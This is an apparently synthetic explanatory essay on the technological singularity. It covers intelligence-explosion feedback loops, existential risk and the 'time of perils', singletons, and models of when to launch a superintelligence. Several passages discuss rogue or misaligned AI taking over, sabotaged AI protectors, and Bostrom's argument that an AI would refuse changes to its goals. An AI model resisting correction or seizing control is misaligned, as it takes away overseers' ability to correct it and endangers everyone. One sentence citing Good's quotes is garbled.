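# The technological singularity, power and risk: what it would make inevitable, and how expecting it shapes policy

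## What a singularity is and what it is said to change

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence grows so fast that it far surpasses human intelligence and breaks with earlier history. The usual proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. Writers have variously predicted that humanity will be safe once it has passed through the singularity, that whoever reaches it first will rule permanently, and that small groups will gain the means to kill millions. These predictions conflict, but nearly all start from a short argument that a British statistician published in 1965.

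### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes leave out this condition when they quote the passage. Researchers would now ask whether the machine is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Good also wrote, in a line that organism.earth's *All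 quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased, for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word to Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, only faster. For Vinge the essential thing was superhuman intellect, whether it came from computers, from networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He compared its arrival to the evolution of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve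 many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would bring an equally sharp break, and he expected existing models of the world to fail at that point. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treated the singularity and the intelligence explosion as the same thing. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), preferred to drop the first term because people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up an "almost millenarian" air. A popular argument for a singularity extrapolates from economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of the same size would bring the doubling time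 down to about two weeks. Bostrom reports these figures but doesn't rely much on them, since two past jumps are weak evidence for a third and Good's argument doesn't need them.

### Three feedback loops

Good's argument needs an account of how machines would improve machines. Good treated design as a single activity, but *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides it into three loops that would run at very different speeds.

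In the software loop, AI takes over the work of researchers at AI companies. It finds better training algorithms and produces better training data, which yield a new model that does the same research better. The main delay is the three months or so needed to train a leading model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories produce more powerful chips. The added computing power leads to better AI, which designs better chips, but factories need many months to adopt a new technology and print enough chips to matter. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips support AI that designs better robots, but new factories take years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and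 AI companies hold all the data about how their own staff do it, whereas robotics has progressed slowly.

Handing a loop over to AI would speed up research once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The simplest model assumes that each doubling of the total research effort so far brings *r* doublings of output, and that all the output goes back into research as extra labour. Each doubling of effort then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.4, each takes about 50% more time and progress slows. The range that Davidson and colleagues cite for software runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2, which is why they give software alone only an even chance of accelerating. Hardware looks more favourable because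 each past doubling of research on chips has brought roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though the figure would be lower if only the thinking part of the research grew.

The loops would build on one another, since a later loop opens up new work for those already running. This gives three types of intelligence explosion. "Effective compute" in the table means computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, the remaining possible gains in software alone would produce about four such improvements.

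| Type | Work that AI does | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | About 50% | 10^12 times | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the US |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Many months | About 75% | 10^18 times | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
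| Full-stack | AI and chip research, chip production | Years | About 90% | 10^23 times, using energy captured on Earth | A much wider group, including industrial powers such as China and the Gulf states |

Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The order of the rows is more reliable than any single figure, and it counts against the common picture of a singularity that happens overnight. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, which Davidson and colleagues think is very unlikely when training one model takes months. In one of their scenarios, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, so AI improves at about its 2020 to 2024 pace for some time. Progress becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded the industrial base.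 *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies already use their own models in AI research, and that experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates what an intelligence explosion might bring with a thought experiment in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. That century produced penicillin and the theory of computation, but also the atomic bomb.

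### Terms for the outcome

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else. A superintelligence would also outdo the best physicists and diplomats. The transition is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, however long it takes. In surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014, experts gave a 10% chance that it would take under two years and a 75% chance that it would take under thirty. Bostrom expected a faster transition than they did.

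*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disease that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world regime that permanently blocked all further progress. Under the second half of the definition, people could live through the transition and still end up in an existential catastrophe.

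State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. The standard example, used in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid collision. If humanity has no way to deflect an asteroid, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is danger that humanity faces once, from making a particular change. Switching on the first superintelligence might carry such a risk. Waiting ten years wouldn't by itself change that risk, although what people did in those years might. Some writers combine the two ideas and argue that humanity is in a period of vulnerability, a time of unusually high existential risk that ends if humanity survives it. Carl Sagan called this the "time of perils", and *Existential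 Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how one might end.

The remaining terms concern power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A state might have one if its AI could disable every rival's nuclear weapons before anyone launched them. The advantage depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

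A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires that the agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Whoever held a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton by stopping others from catching up, but might choose not to. A singleton could also form without such an advantage, for example if states agreed to create one after a terrible war.

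### What "inevitable" can mean

Much of the argument about singularities turns on the word "inevitable", which covers claims of very different strength.

The simplest claim is that a singularity will happen. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings an economic or military edge, and a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. His claim is conditional, and he allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case hardware could level off long before it matched a brain. Chalmers also qualified his first premise, which LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* gives as the claim that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that would stop the process, such as a war that destroyed the chip industry.

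It is easy to accept that a singularity would shift power or risk in some way, because the claim doesn't specify a direction. Machines that outdid every human expert would hardly leave armies, wages and the odds of survival exactly as they were. But in the analysis of Davidson and colleagues, a large software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many.

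The claims that would matter most to a government are that a singularity would shift power in one particular way, such as by giving the leader lasting control. These claims need separate support, because confidence that a singularity will happen isn't evidence for them. Someone could give a singularity a 90% chance and be certain that it would shift power somehow, but put the chance that the leader would then gain lasting control at only 30%, for an overall chance of 27%. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but in the same passage he called it an open question. Vinge believed that nobody could prevent the singularity, but also that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

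### How much risk, and whose

Claims about the amount of risk similarly need to be separated from claims about who bears it. Bostrom measures the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. These measures don't determine who bears the risk. A disaster that is certain to kill 80 million people in one region has the same expected number of deaths as a danger that gives each of eight billion people a 1% chance of dying, but the first would destroy particular countries and the second might destroy none.

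The measures also leave out who controls the risk. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe this century is 10%. The risk could come from one government with a superintelligence it doesn't fully understand, or from ten thousand laboratories each able to make a lethal virus. Everyone bears the risk in both cases, because an existential catastrophe would ruin everyone's future. But inspectors could monitor the one government, if it let them in, and would struggle to monitor all the laboratories.

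A forecast that power will become more concentrated does not establish whether the world will become more or less dangerous. A singleton could remove one source of danger by ending arms races. But if it turned bad, no rival state could overtake it and nobody could emigrate, so Bostrom warned that all the eggs would be in one basket. Toner and colleagues describe how automated AI research could increase both danger and the concentration of power, by weakening human oversight and widening the gap in power between the leading companies and everyone else.

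Four views of the singularity differ on what it would change. Some writers hold that surviving the transition ends the period of danger, because a civilisation that could use superintelligence could protect itself from nearly every other threat. Others expect whoever is ahead to gain lasting control and the power to impose lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse. A third group expects destructive power to reach more hands through diffusion, as the technology passes from its first developers to others by trade, copying, leaks or theft. A fourth expects no sudden break, only a powerful technology that spreads at the pace of earlier ones. They disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up enough to give someone a large lead, whether that lead would last, how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it (the offence-defence balance), and whether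 decisions made now would still affect the world after the transition.

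## The view that surviving the transition ends the period of danger

On this view, a successful transition would lower existential risk so far that civilisation's expected lifespan would be hundreds of thousands of years or far longer. The view assumes that risk is high now and that it would fall very far and stay low after such a transition, and most of the dispute is about the second assumption.

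### A dangerous age that ends

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined the same sequence on many planets. Intelligent life discovers science and almost at once gains the power to alter its world. Some civilisations limit what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, quotes the passage and takes the name of the hypothesis from it. Sagan blamed a gap between power and wisdom, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has a similar concern. His January 2026 essay is called "The Adolescence of Technology", which likens this period to a stage that people grow out of if they survive it. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei found it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI is about to bring.

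The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction alone. These are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have about a 48% chance of lasting four hundred years and under a 3% chance of lasting two thousand. So anyone who accepts these estimates and still expects humanity to have a long future must also expect the risk to fall.

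In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology that people can now foresee, including cures for disease, space travel and weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. It could then reduce or remove the other existential risks. His main example was advanced nanotechnology, which he feared armies or terrorists would use. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first could manage nanotechnology. If, for illustration, nanotechnology carries a 10% risk and superintelligence 20%, the total risk is 28% when nanotechnology comes first and 20% when superintelligence does. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

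A singleton could also act as a protector, because all singletons, Bostrom argues, can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, which states join for fear that others will. It could also prevent a race to colonise space that used up resources everyone would later need, or competition that slowly bred out whatever people value. Bostrom thought such problems might be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers at the top. On this argument, the danger comes partly from how the world is organised, so better technology alone wouldn't remove it.

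### Shulman's seven reasons

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gives the most concrete account of how risk could fall. He was responding to a post on the EA Forum, *The discount rate is not zero*. The post calculated that continuing dangers leave humanity about 8,200 more years in expectation. In a comment from September 2022, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Shulman predicted that existential risk would probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gave seven reasons, each in about a line. The right-hand column below explains what each development would have to achieve.

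| Development | Protective work |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology that make people immune to natural disasters | Deflect large asteroids, and feed everyone for years if volcanic ash dimmed the sun |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation against disease | Spot a new pathogen, natural or engineered, before it has spread far, and stop it passing between people even without a vaccine |
| Technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Grow a whole country's food with little sunlight |
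| Cheap local production | Let one surviving region make its own medicines, machines and chips, and rebuild from there |
| Space colonisation | Keep settlements alive without supplies from Earth, far enough apart that one disaster can't reach them all |
| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI | Find a rogue system and stop it before it can do irreparable damage, every time |
| Stable policies, such as treaties that AI police enforce | Hold every state to a ban on weapons of mass destruction for as long as civilisation lasts, without breaking down or falling into one party's hands |

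The seven don't matter equally. Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in ten thousand per century, so protection from asteroids and volcanoes removes very little of the total risk. Space settlement helps less than it seems to. Thorstad points out that a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth, and that a group able to release a pathogen on Earth could probably ship it to another planet too. Distance would give real protection only once people lived many light years apart, which would take millennia. Most of the reduction in risk would therefore have to come from disease control, AI that blocks other AI, and enforcement that lasts.

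In the discussion under Shulman's comment, one critic thought that attacks by misaligned AI alone could keep the risk at 1% to 5% per century. The reply was that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it has so much room to grow, since the solar system could support trillions of AIs for every living person. Once aligned AIs had filled that room, a newly built rogue would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantage. A defender of this position put the remaining risk at around one in a million per century, similar to the chance of meeting an alien civilisation. His estimate excluded the possibility that the universe is a computer simulation that somebody might switch off.

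Being outnumbered would defeat a rogue AI that had to gather resources before it could do harm, but wouldn't by itself defeat one that needed only a small laboratory and a single lethal virus. The sensors and barriers in the second row of the table would have to stop that kind of attack. The reasons therefore depend on one another, and a serious gap in one could leave the risk well above one in a million.

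### What a fall in risk is worth

Thorstad, a philosopher, built a model to test how much the importance of preventing an existential catastrophe depends on whether there is a time of perils. He started from a simpler model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of a catastrophe that ends all value. The expected value of the whole future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand times if it is 0.1%.

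Suppose an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the value of this century and of the chance to reach later ones. The expected gain is the product, *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half of one century's value, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When risk is higher in every century, there is more of it to remove now, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

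Few people who work on existential risk believe that their work is worth at most one extra century. Thorstad tried several changes to rescue the larger figure. Letting the value of a century grow with the square of its distance in the future raised the worth of a 10% cut, at 20% risk, only to about 4.5 present centuries. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century at once was worth five-ninths of a century. What did work was a time of perils. In this version, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level *s* permanently. A safe future, *S*, is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, and a cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth

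*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which can never exceed *f* × *v*. Nearly all the value comes from the second term, the improved chance of reaching the safe future.

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the safe future is worth 999 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of surviving it by 0.02. Humanity must still survive the next century, which has a probability of 0.8, so the cut is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or almost exactly 16 centuries. With a later risk of 0.01%, the safe future is worth 9,999 centuries and the cut is worth 160. The text of Thorstad's paper gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula both give 16. The table below gives the value of the same cut, in present centuries, for other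 cases.

| Later risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

When the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the 160 falls to 3 and the 16 to 0.4. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long, so preventing a catastrophe this century mostly just delays one. A high later risk also reduces the value, because even the safe future is worth only 99 centuries if its risk is 1% per century. For the hypothesis to make much difference, the dangerous period has to be short and the risk afterwards very low.

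These figures are probably too small, because the model assumes that later risk and the value of each century stay constant. In comments on the EA Forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader objected that later risk shouldn't be constant, since a disaster that could kill 10 billion people on one planet might not kill a far larger population spread over many. The same reader thought that a civilisation using much of the Sun's energy could be worth a billion times as much per century as the present one. Thorstad agreed that constant value was unrealistic. On risk, he answered that humanity would have a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk kept falling exponentially, and fast, and that somebody has to explain what would cause this.

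### Why wisdom and wealth may not be enough

Such an explanation is hard to give because the usual argument that risk is high now also suggests that risk will rise. The argument is that new technologies have given humanity new ways to destroy itself, and future technologies will be more powerful still.

Sagan hoped that wisdom would catch up with power, but Thorstad finds this short on detail. Ord compares humanity to a young person who will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, and Thorstad asks how much safety each would bring. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. But reducing a risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by two thousand. Caring twenty times as much about a danger needn't make it exactly twenty times smaller, but it is hard to see why unity would reduce the risk that much. As for patience,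 some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The argument from wealth is better developed, and Thorstad thinks it is probably the best one for the hypothesis. He examined a 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In its model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people get richer, another holiday or car adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. A sensible society would therefore move more and more of its workers and scientists into safety. Risk would rise for a time and then fall towards zero, much as some economists expect pollution to rise and then fall as countries grow rich.

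Thorstad's main objection is that most of these writers fear engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, which come from advances in technology rather than from consumption. The same advances contribute to both the dangerous and the protective sides of the economy. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could be used to push one towards it, and Ord is among those who think that developing such a system now would be a bad idea for that reason. A further problem is that Aschenbrenner's result assumes a society that divides its resources as well as possible. Real countries have a motive to leave the expense of safety to others, because everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they paid for it.

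These objections show that the case for a large fall in risk is incomplete, but not that risk will stay high. One commenter on the forum version argued that risk can't always have been 20% per century, or humans wouldn't be here. If it has risen recently, the commenter continued, it may stay up or come down again, and there is no reason to treat a fall as much more surprising than a plateau. Another replied that risk could come down in many ways besides a quick fall to a very low level, and that it could also oscillate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity's surviving a billion years.

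Moderate doubt that risk will fall also reduces the value of cutting it by less than one might expect. Suppose risk has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% after two centuries and a 90% chance of staying at 20% forever. The 10% cut is then worth about 16 centuries, a tenth of the 160 it would be worth if the fall were certain. Shulman reasoned this way when he wrote that even a 50% chance of reaching a stable, safe state would give civilisation a very long life expectancy. The cut would be worth only one century if one were more than 99% confident that no such state is coming.

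### What a singularity would add

The singularity matters here because it could bring both things the model requires, an early end to the dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. If AI did a century's research in a few years, Shulman's protective technologies might arrive within decades, and the dangerous period could end this century. With *N* equal to 1, the 10% cut is worth 20 centuries at a later risk of 0.1% and 200 at a later risk of 0.01%. At the one in a million that Shulman's defender suggested, it is worth about 20,000 centuries. A superintelligence would also be a reason to expect such low figures, since it would be able to watch for dangers and respond to them far better than any present government. Familiar trends such as growing wisdom and wealth seem too weak to divide a risk by thousands.

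Thorstad's criticisms don't reach this version. In a footnote, he mentions the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, and sets it aside because a reply would need more space than a paper allows. So someone who accepts everything in the paper can still hold the view, provided that the whole weight rests on AI. (He has argued separately, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that such a rapid rise in machine intelligence is unlikely.)

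David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, breaks the AI version into 18 premises. Many concern whether risk is high today or how good the future would be. Five bear directly on whether aligned AI would end the danger: that it is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks, that it stops any misaligned AI built later, that it stays aligned indefinitely, that no malicious group ever controls it, and that there is no fatal danger nobody has thought of. Bernard assigns no probabilities, but if each of the five had a 75% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 24%. As Bernard notes, they are probably linked, because an AI able to prevent pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a rogue AI, and that raises the figure. A 24% chance would still leave about a quarter of the value in Thorstad's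 table.

### Whether safety needs one authority

Some of the developments Shulman describes don't require anyone to be in charge. A country that can grow food without sunlight is protected whatever its neighbours do, and a city with good air filters is safer from a new virus even if the next city has none. If such protection were cheap and effective enough, many independent states could protect themselves. Weapons treaties and the control of rogue AI are different, because a single exception can threaten everyone.

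Shulman's defenders would meet that need without making one state supreme. Governments could sign binding treaties to give up war with weapons of mass destruction, and hand enforcement to AI systems that all the parties had built or inspected together. Each government would trust the enforcer because its own experts had examined it. Whether this arrangement would be a singleton depends on the enforcer's powers. Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain many different independent agents, and could even consist of a moral code that enforced itself. But an enforcer limited to weapons wouldn't have the control over taxation and territory that a singleton needs. The argument therefore requires some authority, at least over the worst weapons, that no state can leave or overpower, but this need not be a world government or a conqueror. Rethink Priorities asks how much freedom people would have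 to give up for that, and it may be a lot if anyone with a laboratory could build a weapon.

Such an authority would have to last a very long time. If it collapsed and risk returned to 20% per century, the future would again be worth only four centuries, so in Thorstad's model a collapse is almost as bad as extinction. To keep the later risk at 0.1% per century, the authority would have to last 100,000 years on average, even if nothing else ever went wrong. For 0.01%, it would have to last a million years, and no human institution has lasted even 10,000.

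Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that a machine might do better, because an agent judges every option by its present goals, including the option of changing those goals. He reasoned that an agent that wants to protect people can foresee that it would protect them less if it had a different goal, so it will refuse to change. He restricted the argument to a superintelligence with one clearly identified top goal, and recommended building it that way. Developers instead shape today's leading models by training them on data and feedback, without writing in a single top goal. Even where the argument applies, it rules out only a deliberate change of goals. A protector might still be sabotaged, or make an error in designing its successor. IEET's *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* uses the term "clumsy fingers problem" for the danger that a friendly superintelligence destroys humanity by accident.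 Such an accident would be worse in a world with one protector than in a world with several, because nobody else would be strong enough to limit the damage.

A lasting authority could also be bad. An AI that reliably does what its owners want protects everyone only if its owners want that. Bostrom listed the possibilities that a superintelligence's creators would build it to serve themselves, or that it would produce a false utopia, which seemed desirable at first but had lost something essential to human life. Either could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The abilities that would make a good protector reliable, such as detecting and defeating every challenge, would also keep a bad authority in power permanently. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within it as insurance, which would help if one society stagnated but not if the agency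 governing them all failed.

### If the transition itself goes wrong

In Thorstad's formula, humanity reaches the safe future if it survives the *N* dangerous centuries. The AI version must also include the chance *q* that the transition itself fails, either because the AI is misaligned or because it serves a tyrant who can never be removed. The value *S* must therefore be multiplied by 1 − *q*, the chance that the transition succeeds.

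The 10% cut that was worth 16 centuries is worth 14.4 if *q* is 10%, 8 if it is 50%, and 1.6 if it is 90%. With a later risk of 0.01%, the figures are 144, 80 and 16. A chance of failure that would horrify anyone making the decision therefore weakens the argument only moderately. *q* would have to be about 98% to weaken it as much as extending the dangerous period from two centuries to twenty does.

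Adding *q* on top of a 20% risk per century can count the same danger twice, because most estimates of current risk already include AI. Ord's total of one in six includes a risk of about one in ten from unaligned AI. His figures fit the formula better if *N* is 1, *r* (the risk from everything else) is about 7%, and *q* is 10%. With a later risk of 0.1%, reducing *q* by a tenth, to 9%, then adds about 9.3 centuries to the expected future, and reducing *r* by a tenth adds about 6.3. Making the transition safer is more valuable on these numbers, but work on pandemics and nuclear war is still very valuable, because a catastrophe before the transition would lose the same future.

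The same arithmetic can also justify an alarming gamble. If the risk without a transition were 20% in every century forever, the future would be worth four centuries. An immediate transition that lowered the later risk to 0.1% per century would be worth 999 centuries multiplied by 1 − *q*, which is more than four unless *q* exceeds 99.6%. Someone who took the model literally would accept a 99% chance of ruin. That conclusion assumes that only superintelligence could ever lower the risk, and that the choice is between an immediate transition and none at all. Developers could also wait and use the time to reduce *q*, though this would prolong exposure to every other danger.

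## How long to wait when waiting is also dangerous

Three models compare the danger of waiting for a safer transition with the danger of going ahead too soon. They produce very different launch dates, mainly because they include different losses.

### Speed and cumulative risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the pace of technology as a whole. In their simplest model, humanity passes through levels of technology in order, and each level has a danger per year that reflects its defences as well as its weapons. Cumulative risk is the sum, over all levels, of the danger per year multiplied by the years spent at that level. If this sum is *X*, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−*X*).

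Suppose humanity has to pass through two dangerous stages before it is safe. The first lasts 20 years at a risk of 0.5% a year, and the second lasts 30 years at 1% a year. Cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the chance of survival is 67%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the stages would last 10 and 15 years, cumulative risk would be 0.2, and the chance of survival would be 82%. Humanity would be safe by year 25 instead of year 50, though people living through the faster version might well think it more dangerous, because the annual risk would double in year 10 instead of year 20. Stopping at the first stage would be worse than either, because cumulative risk would reach 0.4 after 80 years and then keep rising.

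This result holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed. It also requires every technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology but safeguards improve at their own pace, dividing the danger by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows roughly as the square root of time, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. An intelligence explosion could resemble the second case if AI sped up weapons research but not inspections or treaties.

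Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safeguards to keep up better than that, since richer societies have reason to spend more on safety. Even so, speed helps only slightly in their simulation. They put today's risk at about 0.1% a year and humanity's chance of long-term survival at 65%. Leaping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

So far, the example includes only state risk. If developing new technology also carries transition risk, the advice can change. When each experiment carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't affect the total, because the same experiments happen sooner. But rushing may make each experiment more dangerous, for example because nobody has time to learn from the last one. Suppose doubling the speed quadruples the transition risk per year. The dangerous period is half as long, so the total transition risk doubles. The table adds such a risk to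 the example above, with a value of 0.1 at normal speed.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Double | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Four times | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Eight times | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 43% |

Doubling the speed still helps here, but going faster than that makes things worse. The safest speed is the one at which the two risks are equal, so if transition risk were already larger than state risk at normal speed, slowing down would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in the revised version of their paper, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this kind of transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite. They add that the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. In their December 2025 abstract,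 they go further and write that the safest rate "may easily be high".

Part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that a sensible society would respond to faster development with stricter safety measures. These measures help most when one covers many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against accidents at every laboratory. They help less when each laboratory has to buy its own equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

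### Binder's rule

Damon Binder's 2021 model is about when to launch a superintelligence that would end all other existential risks if the launch succeeded. Let *S* now be the chance that humanity survives until the launch, with *q* still the chance that the transition fails. The chance of a good outcome is *S* × (1 − *q*). Each year of waiting lowers *S* by the background danger, *h*, while safety work raises 1 − *q*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage gain in 1 − *q* is larger than *h*, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal.

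If safety work reduces *q* at a steady rate *k*, the yearly gain is *kq*/(1 − *q*). Setting this equal to *h* gives the risk at which to launch:

*q* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

Suppose *q* starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year (so *k* is about 0.105), while the background danger is 0.1% a year. In the first year *q* falls to 18%, which raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, far more than the 0.1% background danger. After about 29 years, *q* is down to about 1%, and another year raises the chance of success only from 99% to 99.1%, a gain that no longer exceeds the background danger.

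An actor that cares mainly about its own survival will use a different *h*. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put the danger to itself at 1% a year. By the same formula, it would launch after only eight years, when *q* was about 9%. For humanity as a whole, which faces a background danger of 0.1% a year, the chance of a good outcome would be about 91% with that launch and 96% with the later one.

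Better safety techniques can therefore tempt such an actor to launch too early. Suppose the government is waiting because the risk is 12%. If someone publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 5%, the government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is 1%. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques could sometimes raise existential risk. In this example, though, the government would otherwise have launched about three years later at 9%, so the technique still helps unless something better would have happened in those three years, such as a treaty or a more careful developer taking the lead.

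### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of extinction against the ordinary risk of dying. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure disease and ageing. He compares launching one to having dangerous surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

His first calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

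(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the second number. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%.

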